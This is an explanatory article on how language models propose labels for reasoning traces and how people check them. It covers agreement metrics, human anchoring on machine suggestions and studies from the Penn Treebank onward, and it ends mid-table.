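# Reasoning labels proposed by language models and checked by people

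## What is a pseudo-label for reasoning?

A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces and people then treat as correct. In a reasoning dataset, the labels describe a reasoning trace, which is the steps a language model writes on the way to an answer. They record which step is wrong, what a step does, or why the answer holds. Researchers use these labels to train models and to test whether a program can find mistakes in an argument. Experts need a lot of time to read long traces closely, so many research groups now have a strong language model label the traces first and then ask people to accept or correct the labels.

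A short invented trace shows what there is to label. Tickets cost £8 each, groups of ten or more get 25% off, and a group of 12 wants to know what it will pay. A model answers in five steps:

1. First find the full price for the group, then take off the discount.
2. Tickets cost £8 each, and groups of ten or more get 25% off.
3. Twelve tickets at £8 cost £92.
4. The discount is 25% of £92, which is £23.
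5. So the group pays £92 − £23 = £69.

Step 3 is wrong. Twelve eights are 96, and the group should pay £72.

### Four ways to label the same trace

An annotator could mark each step as right or wrong, or name the function of each step:

| Step | Correct? | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | planning |
| 2 | right | restatement |
| 3 | wrong | reasoning |
| 4 | depends on the rule | reasoning |
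| 5 | depends on the rule | conclusion |

The annotator could also grade how convincing the whole trace is, say 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or write an explanation, such as "Step 3 gives 12 × 8 as 92 instead of 96, and the later steps calculate correctly from the wrong figure."

A calculator is enough to check step 3. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) automated this kind of check for simple arithmetic and logic. After each step, the researchers had the model write out what remained of the original expression, and a program compared its value with the original's. If the problem is (3 + 5) × 2 and the first step adds 3 and 5, the remaining expression should be 8 × 2, and both equal 16. This check misses some errors because a wrong simplification occasionally has the right value.

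Steps 4 and 5 are harder. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct, since a quarter of 92 is 23, but £23 is not the discount. Datasets have different conventions for such steps. Under the rules of *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect, while a step that repairs the mistake is correct. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) passes a step that only restates the current position, but fails one that treats the earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a separate label, "accumulation error", for mistakes that a step inherits. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, record only the earliest step that commits to a false claim, so they don't have to judge the steps after it. Step 4 is therefore wrong in one dataset,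 an accumulation error in another and unlabelled in a third, so whether a step is correct can be checked only after someone has fixed the rule.

For the function of a step, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, define eight labels:

- planning: states what to do next
- fact: brings in knowledge from outside the problem and the earlier steps
- reasoning: derives something new from earlier steps
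- restatement: repeats the problem or an earlier step
- assumption: sets up a premise that need not be true
- example: gives a concrete instance of a general idea
- reflection: passes judgement on earlier steps
- conclusion: asserts an intermediate or final answer

The only way to check that step 5 is a conclusion is to see whether people who read the same definitions choose the same label, because no calculation can show it. Here they mostly did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.885, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators tended to disagree over whether a step was reasoning or something else. For example, one annotator labeled a sentence that proposed using the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates as reasoning, and the other labeled it as planning. A function label therefore has a right answer in the weaker sense that the definitions usually determine one label.

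The graded judgement has no right answer of this kind. One reader might give the ticket trace 0.2 because the answer is wrong, and another might give it 0.7 because the plan is sound and the only error is a single multiplication. Lee and colleagues label steps in mathematics and science as logically valid or not, but for statements on debatable issues, such as whether to prohibit flag burning, they use human quality scores between 0 and 1 from an existing collection of arguments. These scores measure how people responded to the arguments. Graded labels can also provide very little information. Yeadon and colleagues asked annotators in a pilot study to judge the coherence of physics solutions, but dropped the question after finding that 92.2% of the judgements had the same value.

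People can only partly check a written explanation. Anyone can verify that "12 × 8 is 96, not 92". "The model added 12 to 80 when it should have added 16" would explain the 92, but nothing in the trace shows that the model made that mistake. A checker can catch false statements and notice when an explanation points to the wrong step, but many different explanations would pass that check, and choosing the best one is a matter of judgement.

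### Where the term comes from

The term "pseudo-label" comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains models on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the field's oldest methods, self-training, as a loop. A classifier learns from the labelled examples and predicts labels for the rest. Its most confident predictions join the training set as pseudo-labels, and a new classifier learns from the enlarged set. Selecting by confidence is meant to keep out wrong labels, on the assumption that a classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between classes. A low confidence threshold lets in more wrong labels, and these errors can compound because the next classifier learns from them. A very high threshold relies heavily on a confidence measure that is itself based on a small labelled sample.

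Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, gave the method its name and left out the threshold. Every unlabelled image receives the class with the highest predicted probability, and training uses these classes "as if they were true labels". The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\ell(y_m, f_m) \;+\; \alpha(t)\,\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{m=1}^{n'}\ell(y'_m, f'_m)$$

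The first part averages the penalty ℓ for mismatches between the network's outputs f and the true labels y. The second part does the same for the pseudo-labels y′, which the network recomputes at every update. The weight α(t) is zero early in training and rises later, so the network's earliest guesses, which are its worst, don't affect training. On a standard set of handwritten digits with 100 labelled images, adding pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%.

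*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a pseudo-label as a vector of class probabilities that a predictive model assigns to an example and that did not come with the learning problem. When the vector puts all its weight on one class, it can be distinguished from a true label only by its origin. If a dataset does not record where its labels came from, that information cannot be recovered from the labels themselves.

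In this older usage the labeller was normally a classifier that had already learned the task from true labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, instead used GPT-3, a general language model. They put a few labelled examples, eight at most, into the prompt, added a new item, and took the model's output as the label. A sentiment label cost as little as $0.002 this way, against $0.11 on a crowdsourcing platform. For tasks such as summarising, the label was the entire text that GPT-3 produced, so a pseudo-label no longer had to be a class. Confidence played a smaller role than before. In one version of the scheme, people relabel the items on which the model's score is lowest. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) uses the predictions of large general-purpose models directly, with no training for the task.

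Pseudo-labelling extends easily to reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, a language model receives the problem, the correct answer, the earlier steps and the step to be labelled, and replies "correct" or "incorrect" with a brief explanation. Each reply contains two of the four kinds of label. For school mathematics problems in ordinary language, where a program cannot always verify the steps, the researchers relied on this model's labels alone. The procedure does not use the older filter, a confidence score from a classifier trained for the task. Human checking is one way to replace that filter.

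### Four histories of a label

Suppose the model names step 4 as the first wrong step of the ticket trace. If nobody checks that answer, it is a pseudo-label in the plain sense. Anyone who calls it ground truth, the standard for judging other answers right or wrong, claims that the model is accurate enough on traces of this kind. The evidence for that claim has to come from a sample that people have labelled. *PragReST* (2026), a paper on how language models handle implied meaning, uses GPT's error labels throughout its analysis but treats them as "a scalable diagnostic rather than as definitive ground truth".

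A checked label is a pseudo-label that a person has seen and either accepted or replaced. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), an inspector read the first wrong step that GPT proposed and searched the preceding text for an earlier error. If GPT proposed step 4, for example, the inspector would go back and check step 3. The annotators in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrected pre-filled labels on reasoning steps, and those in *OMIBench* (2026) verified and refined rationales (written reasons for an answer) that a language model had drafted. Calling such labels ground truth implies that the checker would have objected to a wrong one, which requires knowledge, attention and some resistance to anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement.

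A blind label comes from a person who has not seen the model's label. That person can still be wrong, but has not copied the model's mistake, so blind labels are the natural standard for evaluating the model. Here "ground truth" means a label that somebody reached independently by applying the rules. Researchers also use "blind" to mean that annotators do not know which model wrote a trace, as in the human study of *PragReST*. Hiding the model's identity does not prevent anchoring on the proposed label if annotators can see it.

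An adjudicated label settles a disagreement. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists annotate 174 of 237 solutions, while two language models separately annotated and debated all 237. The lead author then combined the two sets and resolved the conflicts without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label, but could consult two other language models. These decisions set the label on 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 in the study's central group, those that reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Calling such a label ground truth means that a competent person compared the candidates and preferred it. This is a stronger claim than saying that someone accepted a single suggestion, but for those 16 solutions it rests largely on one person's judgement.

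A single dataset can mix these histories. In *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning*, Lovitt, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained five classifiers to label 1,500 posts and had people check only the 444 on which the classifiers disagreed. The checkers judged 287 of those labels right and replaced the other 157. The remaining 1,056 posts went into training with labels that no person had checked. For validation, the researchers used only posts that were labeled from the start, to avoid scoring their model against its own possible mistakes.

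### Undercorrection and overcorrection

A checker who sees a pseudo-label can accept or reject it, and the label can be right or wrong. That gives four outcomes:

| | Pseudo-label is right | Pseudo-label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | good decision | undercorrection |
| Checker rejects | overcorrection | good decision |

"Right" and "wrong" here describe the label, not the step. Step 3 of the ticket trace contains an error, so a pseudo-label that marks it as correct is wrong, and a checker who lets that label stand has undercorrected. If the model marks the step as an error and the checker changes the label to "correct", the checker has overcorrected.

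Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, who measured both failures in an experiment with 2,784 people, calculate each rate within its own column. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong pseudo-labels that the checker accepts. The overcorrection rate is the share of right pseudo-labels that the checker rejects. The separate denominators matter because the columns are usually very unequal. Take 100 right-or-wrong labels, of which the model gets 90 right. A checker who accepts 4 of the 10 wrong ones has an undercorrection rate of 40%, and one who rejects 9 of the 90 right ones has an overcorrection rate of only 10%. If the same person does both, the dataset ends up with 13 wrong labels where it had 10 before. In general, with C right and I wrong pseudo-labels, an undercorrection rate u and an overcorrection rate o, checking removes more errors than it adds only if

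$$oC < (1-u)I.$$

This holds for labels with two values. With eight functions to choose from, a checker can also replace a wrong label with another wrong one.

Neither rate can be calculated from the finished dataset alone. The checker in the example overwrote 15 of 100 labels, but a reader who knew only that number could not tell that 9 of the changes were for the worse. Beck and colleagues could calculate the rates because experts had already labelled their material.

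### Measuring agreement

Where no such expert labels exist, researchers usually report how far two labellers agree. Percent agreement, the share of items on which both chose the same label, is the simplest measure, and it flatters labellers when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose A and B each judge 100 steps:

| | B says wrong | B says right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
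| A says right | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A and B agree on 90% of the 100 steps. But B marked 90 steps correct, so A would have reached the same agreement by marking every step correct without reading any.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The formula, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives it, is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_O - P_E}{1 - P_E}$$

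where P_O is the observed agreement and P_E the agreement to expect if both labellers gave out labels at random in their own usual proportions. A and B would both say "wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the steps and both say "right" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. For the A who never reads, chance agreement is 90% and kappa is zero.

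Real step labels behave similarly, since most steps are correct. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, human annotators agreed on 87.3% of steps, but their kappa was only 0.42. The researchers report both figures because, they warn, kappa can understate agreement when one class is this rare.

Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among any number of labellers, even when some labels are missing. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and for A and B it is 0.45. It can also weight disagreements by size, which suits graded labels. For the ticket trace, scores of 0.4 and 0.5 would then count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0.4 and 0.9.

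F1 scores one set of labels against a reference set. If B is the reference and the target is wrong steps, A's precision is the fraction of A's "wrong" labels that B also gave (5 of 10), and A's recall is the fraction of B's "wrong" labels that A also gave (5 of 10). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.50. For right steps it is 0.94. Macro F1 averages the two classes, giving 0.72, while micro F1 pools all the decisions and equals plain accuracy, 0.90. A paper could therefore report 0.90, 0.72, 0.50 or 0.44 for the same 100 steps, depending on the metric.

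An F1 score also depends on how the reference labels were made. Lee and colleagues had a language model mark the links between reasoning steps. It scored 0.646 against labels that people had made by hand, and 0.869 against its own output after human editing. The two scores come from different traces, so easier material may explain part of the gap. But an edited reference keeps any wrong labels that the editor didn't change, and the score counts them as correct. Agreement between annotators has the same weakness. Beck and colleagues point out that annotators who have all seen the same suggestions may agree because of them.

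## How are model labels proposed and checked?

Before a person checks a model's label, someone has defined the labels, chosen the model and cut the trace into steps. Each of these decisions affects which errors the checker can find. Suppose a research group wants to record the first wrong step of many traces, and its model marks step 4 of the ticket trace instead of step 3.

### From definitions to published labels

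The group first writes down what counts as an error. In the ticket example, "the earliest step that makes a false claim" is step 3, but the group also needs a rule for harmless mistakes. *AudioProcessBench* told its labelling models to mark a false claim as an error only if a later step relies on it or it appears in the final answer. Under that rule, if the ticket model had mentioned in passing that 12 is a prime number, the false claim would not count as an error.

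Many researchers leave the model to interpret the concept they want to measure. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks in which social scientists used a language model to measure a concept. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and did not define it. Only 4 prompts set out in detail what to include and exclude. Without a definition, a checker can only judge whether the model's labels match her own understanding of a word such as "offensive".

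Next, people label a small set blind, which tests the definitions as well as the model. If two people have the same instructions but one chooses step 3 for the ticket trace and the other step 4, the instructions need work. Lee and colleagues assigned two annotators to each of 31 traces to label the function of each step. The annotators worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and used the results to improve the guidelines and the examples in the model's prompt. Annotators can record more than a label. In *GRACE* (2026), they marked each step as faithful or unfaithful to a source text, chose an error category, explained the error, rated their own confidence and could flag the step for a second opinion.

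The group then runs several models and prompts on the blind set and keeps the combination that matches it best. Lee and colleagues kept one model for labelling the functions of steps (F1 0.865) and another for the links between them. Such a score is too high if the same examples were also used to develop the prompt or the categories. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) tested its labelling model on the same 150 papers used to refine its categories, so the kappas of 0.81 to 0.93 may not hold for the rest of its collection of more than 11,000 papers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers run human evaluations, refined its prompts on 26 papers and tested them on a separate 125. It reported model labels only for questions on which the model's accuracy exceeded 0.75.

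The traces also have to be cut into steps. In *AudioProcessBench*, a language model did this. It had to copy the text exactly, and the steps joined together had to reproduce the trace. It also had to avoid steps shorter than about 80 characters unless they made a single genuine move. Step 3 of the ticket trace has 30 characters. If the model merged it with step 4, a labeller who blamed the multiplication and one who blamed the discount would mark the same step, and nobody could see that they disagreed.

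The chosen model then labels all the traces. For the ticket trace, it returns the wrong label, "step 4", but correctly states in its reason that the discount should be £24, not £23.

Next, a program can automatically check that the answer is a whole number from 1 to 5 and that any words the model quotes appear in the trace. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, answers that failed this kind of check went back to the model up to two more times. The ticket label passes because 4 is a valid step and "£23" appears in that step.

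A person then sees the trace and the proposed label. Checker A works backwards from step 4, finds that a quarter of 92 is 23, asks where the 92 came from and changes the label to 3. Checker B tests only the model's reason, finds it true and accepts the label, which is an undercorrection. Some groups try to reduce undercorrection through how they select or pay checkers. Checkers for *OMIBench* first had to reach 80% agreement with expert labels on a 30-item test. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), an annotator lost $3 for each mistake a colleague caught, and the colleague gained $3.

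When A and B disagreed in *AudioProcessBench*, a third person decided, and the team discarded the trace if all three labels differed. This removes doubtful labels, but it probably also makes the benchmark easier, because the discarded traces are ones that careful people found hard. Adjudicators can be anchored too. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had experts compare a model's label with the existing reference label in shuffled order, so they could not tell which was which. *MemoReason* (2026) had two further readers check corrections along with a sample of items that nobody had flagged, which gave them a chance to catch errors that earlier reviewers had missed.

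Finally, the group publishes the labels. A useful record for the ticket trace would look like this:

| Who | Label | Saw the model's label? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | – |
| Checker A | 3 | yes |
| Checker B | 4 | yes |
| Adjudicator | 3 | yes |

In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), the researchers marked each annotation of word meaning as accepted, deleted, updated or created, and kept an unedited copy of the machine's annotations. With this kind of record, readers can count how many labels people changed and recheck the ones they accepted.

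### A real case: rationales in LIME-LLM

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, used a similar procedure to label rationales, here the words in a text that justify its class. They had built a method for estimating which words drive a classifier's decision and wanted to compare its output with the words people would choose. Of their three datasets, only HateXplain, a hate-speech collection, already had words marked by people. The other two were SST-2, which labels sentences as positive or negative, and CoLA, which labels them as grammatical or not.

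They calibrated on HateXplain. Four models highlighted words under several prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the human marks. The researchers then prepared a seed set of 30 hand-marked sentences for each of the other datasets and used it to refine the prompts, which told the model to predict the class, highlight the words that justified it and explain briefly. The best of seven prompt versions scored as follows:

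| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| CoLA | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

On SST-2, 42% of the words the model highlighted were not in the human rationales. Mihaila and colleagues suggest that grammatical errors are easier to locate than cues to sentiment, which depend more on context. They also report a second F1 for CoLA, 0.81, without explaining why it differs from the first. It may be the macro F1, since the corresponding figure for SST-2, 0.69, is the macro F1.

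With these prompts, the model labelled thousands of training sentences, of which 5,971 from SST-2 and 2,426 from CoLA remained after filtering. The filter kept a sentence only if the model had predicted its known class, and the researchers spot-checked the remaining sentences for incoherent or scattered highlights. The filter doesn't test the rationale, so a model could pass by correctly classifying "a dull film with a great soundtrack" as negative while highlighting "great". In the ticket trace, a similar filter would keep every label from a model that correctly marks £69 as wrong, even if it attributes the error to step 4.

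It is less clear how the test sentences were labelled. Mihaila and colleagues write in the main text that two people labelled them independently, which implies that neither saw a model's suggestions. But in the appendix, they write that two people independently verified rationales that a language model had generated, for 195 SST-2 and 51 CoLA sentences. If the appendix is right, the reported alphas (0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA) measure agreement between people who had seen the same suggestions.

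### What "human-verified" can mean

Papers use "human-verified" and similar phrases for at least three procedures, and they justify different beliefs.

Sometimes people review every label. *OMIBench* did this for its rationales, and *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) did it for the topic tags that a model had proposed for 257 papers. Someone then has the chance to reject each label, but how many wrong labels remain depends on the undercorrection rate, which the review does not measure. A person who looks only at proposals will also miss whatever the model left out, so the reviewers of the 257 papers searched for missing tags as well. Each label may be reviewed by only one person, as in *SearchAuditor* (2026), where a single annotator verified, corrected or discarded the model's proposals for each case.

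In other projects, people check only a random sample of the labels. This lets them estimate the error rate of the whole set, but each label outside the sample is still an unchecked pseudo-label. In *ParallelPARC*, Sultan, Bitton and colleagues (2024) used a model to pick out likely analogies between scientific processes, then randomly split the results into a "gold" set, which people validated, and an unvalidated "silver" set. The majority of annotators agreed with the model on 79.5% of the pairs it rated as likely analogies, so a user of the silver set can expect roughly one in five of its analogies to be wrong.

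The size of the sample matters a lot. If auditors who never make mistakes find no errors in *n* randomly chosen labels, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For 200 labels that is 1.5%, and for 50 it is 5.8%. Desai and colleagues found one case where researchers had validated labels for 68,000 posts using a sample of 50. A sample of that size would miss a category that covers 1% of the posts about 60% of the time.

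An audit also has to report how often reviewers overturned the models' labels, so that readers can estimate the error rate. Two models labeled every trace in *AudioProcessBench*, and two people reviewed 200 of the traces on which the models agreed. The paper reports that these two people agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions, but that figure doesn't show how often they overturned the models' label.

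The third procedure is to review only selected items, such as those on which two models disagree. Readers can assume that a person looked at the selected labels, but should treat the rest as pseudo-labels. If both models marked step 4 of the ticket trace as the error, no person would check that label unless it fell into an audit sample. The error rate among selected items also doesn't carry over to the others. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical text, fact-checkers adjudicated only sections that an annotator or a model had already flagged as suspect, and found accuracy errors in 75% of them.

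### What the checker sees

A proposed label such as "step 4" can be shown to a checker in several ways. The mildest is a line of text beside an empty answer field, so the checker still has to enter a label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared this with the same text marked as coming from an AI and with pre-filled answers. The five annotators of an item were most likely to agree unanimously when the answers were pre-filled.

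Pre-filling can also leave no record of acceptance. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), the suggested label appeared in a box above each tweet, and an annotator who agreed with it did nothing, so the data can't distinguish a label that someone considered from one that nobody read. An accept button at least records an action. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), clinical annotators clicked a tick to accept a suggestion, a pencil to change it or a cross to discard it.

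Checkers can use buttons for labels with a few possible values, but they usually need to edit longer answers freely. In *MuISQA* (2025), annotators could click once to have a model draft an answer from a scientific article, then search the article for evidence and rewrite the draft. Acceptance is then a matter of degree, because an annotator might change one word of the draft or nearly all of it.

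The interface can also hide the suggestion until the checker has answered. The medical experts in *Beyond Majority Vote* judged whether a section contained an error, then read the earlier annotators' comments and judged again. For the ticket trace, this would give a blind label and a checked label from the same person, so a switch from 3 to 4 would be visible. But the checker has to do the whole task before the suggestion can save any time. A group can also withhold the suggestion entirely where it trusts the model least. *VerifyBench* (2025) showed annotators the model's labels for its main set but not for its harder one.

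### Correcting machines before language models

Linguists faced the choice between labelling and correcting more than thirty years ago. In 1993, Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, described the Penn Treebank, over 4.5 million words of text in which every word has a part-of-speech tag such as noun or adjective. A program proposed the tags and people corrected them. To test this method, four annotators each tagged four texts by hand and then corrected four that the program had tagged:

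| | By hand | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Errors against a benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting was better than tagging on every measure. But the annotators always corrected after they had tagged, and they had trained for 15 hours in correcting and only 6 in tagging, so practice may explain part of the gain. Their tool kept the program's tag next to the correction, which helped the team spot recurring errors. The team removed the wrong machine tags from the version it distributed. Annotators later proofread the sentence structure of a million words quickly, at about 4,000 words an hour. At that speed they could find gross errors but had no time to decide whether they agreed with every detail.

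Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, tested how good the program had to be by training eight taggers, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%, and giving their output to two annotators. Only the worst tagger made the work significantly slower than the others did. The effect on accuracy depended on the annotator. With the best tagger, the weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1%, while the stronger annotator's barely changed. With a tagger that was 81.6% accurate, the stronger annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%. Each of these comparisons covers only 25 sentences. The stronger annotator's mistakes were scattered without suggestions, but with the best tagger's suggestions this annotator repeated the tagger's error of labelling past participles as adjectives. Both annotators felt that they had concentrated more without suggestions.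 Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, in *Pre-annotation Matters*, similarly found that annotators of an Alsatian dialect adjusted their effort to how good the suggestions seemed.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether people who correct a parser's labels end up with final labels biased towards the parser's. Annotators gave each word a part-of-speech tag, identified the word it depends on and labelled the relation between the two. For each of 360 sentences by learners of English, the researchers randomly assigned roles to five trained annotators. One labelled the sentence from scratch and another reviewed that work. Two more reviewed the output of two different parsers, Turbo and RBG. The three reviews produced three sets of reference labels, and the fifth annotator ranked them wherever they differed. Reviewers did not know whether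 a person or a parser had made the labels, and they had to approve every line explicitly.

The parsers' scores, as the percentage of words with both the dependency and the relation right, depended heavily on the reference:

| Reference labels | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Person's labels, reviewed | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's labels, reviewed | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's labels, reviewed | 84.42 | 87.87 |

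The two parsers are practically tied when scored against the human reference. Each scores clearly higher than the other when the reference is a corrected version of its own output, and Turbo's apparent errors fall by more than a third. Each parser also scores higher against its rival's corrected output than against the human reference, because the two parsers share some choices that people would not have made on their own.

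The rankings suggest that the higher scores were not the fairer ones, because the parsers had not led reviewers to better labels. Where the references differed, judges preferred the human one in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. That share rose to between 74% and 85% when a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made, and was 52% to 58% when both parsers had made the same choice. The comparison is not quite even, since two people worked on each human reference and one on each parser-based reference. Marcus and colleagues compared one person's tagging with one person's correcting, which may partly explain why they reached the opposite conclusion about quality.

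LIME-LLM could have the same problem, because it runs on a Claude model and its SST-2 and CoLA test rationales may have started as a language model's suggestions. When Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude with Gemini, the method's score for ranking words fell from 0.598 to 0.544 on CoLA, stayed level on SST-2 and rose from 0.626 to 0.659 on HateXplain, where people had supplied the rationales. That pattern would fit Claude having a small advantage on rationales that a model may have suggested, but the evidence is weak because each dataset had 50 sentences.

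Berzak and colleagues proposed a compromise in which people review the labels that several parsers agree on and produce the rest from scratch. *AudioProcessBench* similarly uses an audit when its two models agree, and two human annotators for each trace it keeps on which they disagree. The team chose models from different families to make shared mistakes less likely.

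## How closely do model and human labels agree?

Models and people give the same verdict on more than nine in ten answers to maths problems. They agree less often on what a step does or what kind of mistake it contains, but so do two people who label the same trace separately. A model's agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for agreement between people. Both scores also depend on what the researchers count as a match.

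### Final answers

Whether a solution reached the right answer is the easiest thing to label, because the labeller usually has the right answer to hand. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, collected thousands of solutions to maths problems from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. GPT-4o mini labelled the training solutions as correct or incorrect. For the test sets, the researchers hired master's students in technical subjects, who judged each solution with the question and a reference answer in front of them. Each of the three test sets had 1,000 solutions:

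| Problems | Agreement | Kappa (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice algebra | 90.9% | 0.82 |
| Chinese school exercises | 94.8% | 0.90 |
| Olympiad problems | 93.4% | 0.87 |

Afzal and colleagues report only percentage agreement, but the kappas can be calculated because each set was balanced so that half the solutions were correct. When one labeller marks exactly half the solutions "correct", chance agreement is 50% whatever the other labeller does, so 90.9% agreement gives a kappa of (0.909 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.82.

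Afzal and colleagues concluded that the model's labels were generally reliable but called for caution in evaluation. They don't say whether the students could see the model's labels, or which label was right when the two differed. Agreement was lowest on the multiple-choice problems, where a labeller mostly has to compare two letters, so some of the disagreements may be human mistakes. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025, and stronger models probably do better now.

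A reference answer helps less when many different wordings would be correct. *PragReST* trained Qwen3 models to work out implied meanings, such as what someone means by calling a town a chimney. The original version of the model judged whether each new answer was correct by comparing it with the reference, and it agreed with a human consensus on 80 of 100 answers. Both the judge and the questions differ from those in the GPT-4o mini comparison, so the subject matter may not explain the whole gap.

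### Functions of steps

Nobody has a reference answer for what a step does, so researchers can only compare the model's labels with people's. Lee and colleagues tested five models on the same traces their annotators had labeled. The annotators agreed with each other on the eight functions with an alpha of 0.885, and the best model agreed with the human labels with an alpha of 0.820. The gap was larger for the links between steps, where the annotators reached 0.919 and the best model 0.677. The models often mislabeled facts, reflections and conclusions as reasoning. This can also cause errors in the links, because a step's function limits which links it can have.

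In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave each step one or two of 15 labels, including "retrieval" (finding a relevant fact), "framing" (setting up the problem) and "self-verification". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat each proposed labels, a set of rules combined them, and GPT-5 decided when the rules left fewer than two labels. To test the result, two PhD students independently labelled 775 steps from 100 traces, which took them about 9 and 12 hours. The researchers counted a strict match when two sets of labels were identical and a lenient match when one set contained the other.

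| Pair | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 51.3% | 83.4% |
| Annotator 1 and the models | 45.8% | 88.7% |
| Annotator 2 and the models | 41.4% | 78.3% |

Under strict matching, the two human annotators agree with each other more than either agrees with the models. Under lenient matching, annotator 1 agrees with the models more than with annotator 2.

Part of the reason is how many labels people gave. Suppose the models label step 2 of the ticket trace, which repeats the price and the discount, as "retrieval" and "framing". A person who writes only "retrieval" gets a lenient match, but one who adds "explanation" does not, even though she also shares a label with the models. Lenient matching therefore favours people who give a single label, and Wang and colleagues note that annotator 1 tended to do so.

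Lenient matches also happen more easily by chance. Under lenient matching, the two students' kappa is 0.832, almost the same as their percentage agreement, which implies a chance agreement of about 1%. But if one person picks one label at random from 15 and the other has two, they match by chance 2 times in 15, or 13% of the time. With that figure, kappa would be about 0.81. The correction is small here because there are many labels, but it grows as the number of labels shrinks. Wang and colleagues also sorted their 15 labels into four broad groups and compared the full procedure with DeepSeek-Chat alone on 12,294 steps. Grouping the labels raised strict agreement from 36.3% to 48.4% but lowered kappa from 0.361 to 0.294. The percentage alone would make the broad groups look more reliable.

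On those 12,294 steps, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat gave identical labels only 28.5% of the time and agreed 53.8% of the time under lenient matching. The two students agreed much more often on their smaller sample. A figure for "agreement with a model" can therefore depend heavily on which model the researchers chose.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, studied agents, which are models that work with tools such as a command line. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, assigned one of six functions to each step: understanding, planning, reasoning, tool use, verification or finalisation. Three people then labelled 60 spans, or short stretches of a trace, without seeing the model's labels:

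| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 63.2% | 0.470 |
| Model with individual people | 76.0% | 0.644 |
| Model with the majority | 90.9% | 0.868 |

These people agreed far less than the annotators in Lee and colleagues' study, although they had fewer labels to choose from. Lee's annotators were four of the paper's authors, and they labelled whole traces. Familiarity with the definitions may affect agreement more than the number of labels does.

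### Individuals and majorities

Simple arithmetic explains how a model can match the majority on 90.9% of spans when people match one another on only 63.2%.

Suppose that each span has a usual label, the one that most careful readers would give. Three annotators each give it 80% of the time. On the remaining spans they slip, each in a different way, so their slips never coincide. Two annotators then agree only when both give the usual label, which happens on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of spans. A majority forms when at least two of the three give it, which happens on

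$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or about 90% of spans. Now add a model that gives the usual label 90% of the time. It matches any one annotator on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of spans, because the annotator's slips count against it. It matches the majority on 90%, because the vote has removed those slips.

| | Invented annotators | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
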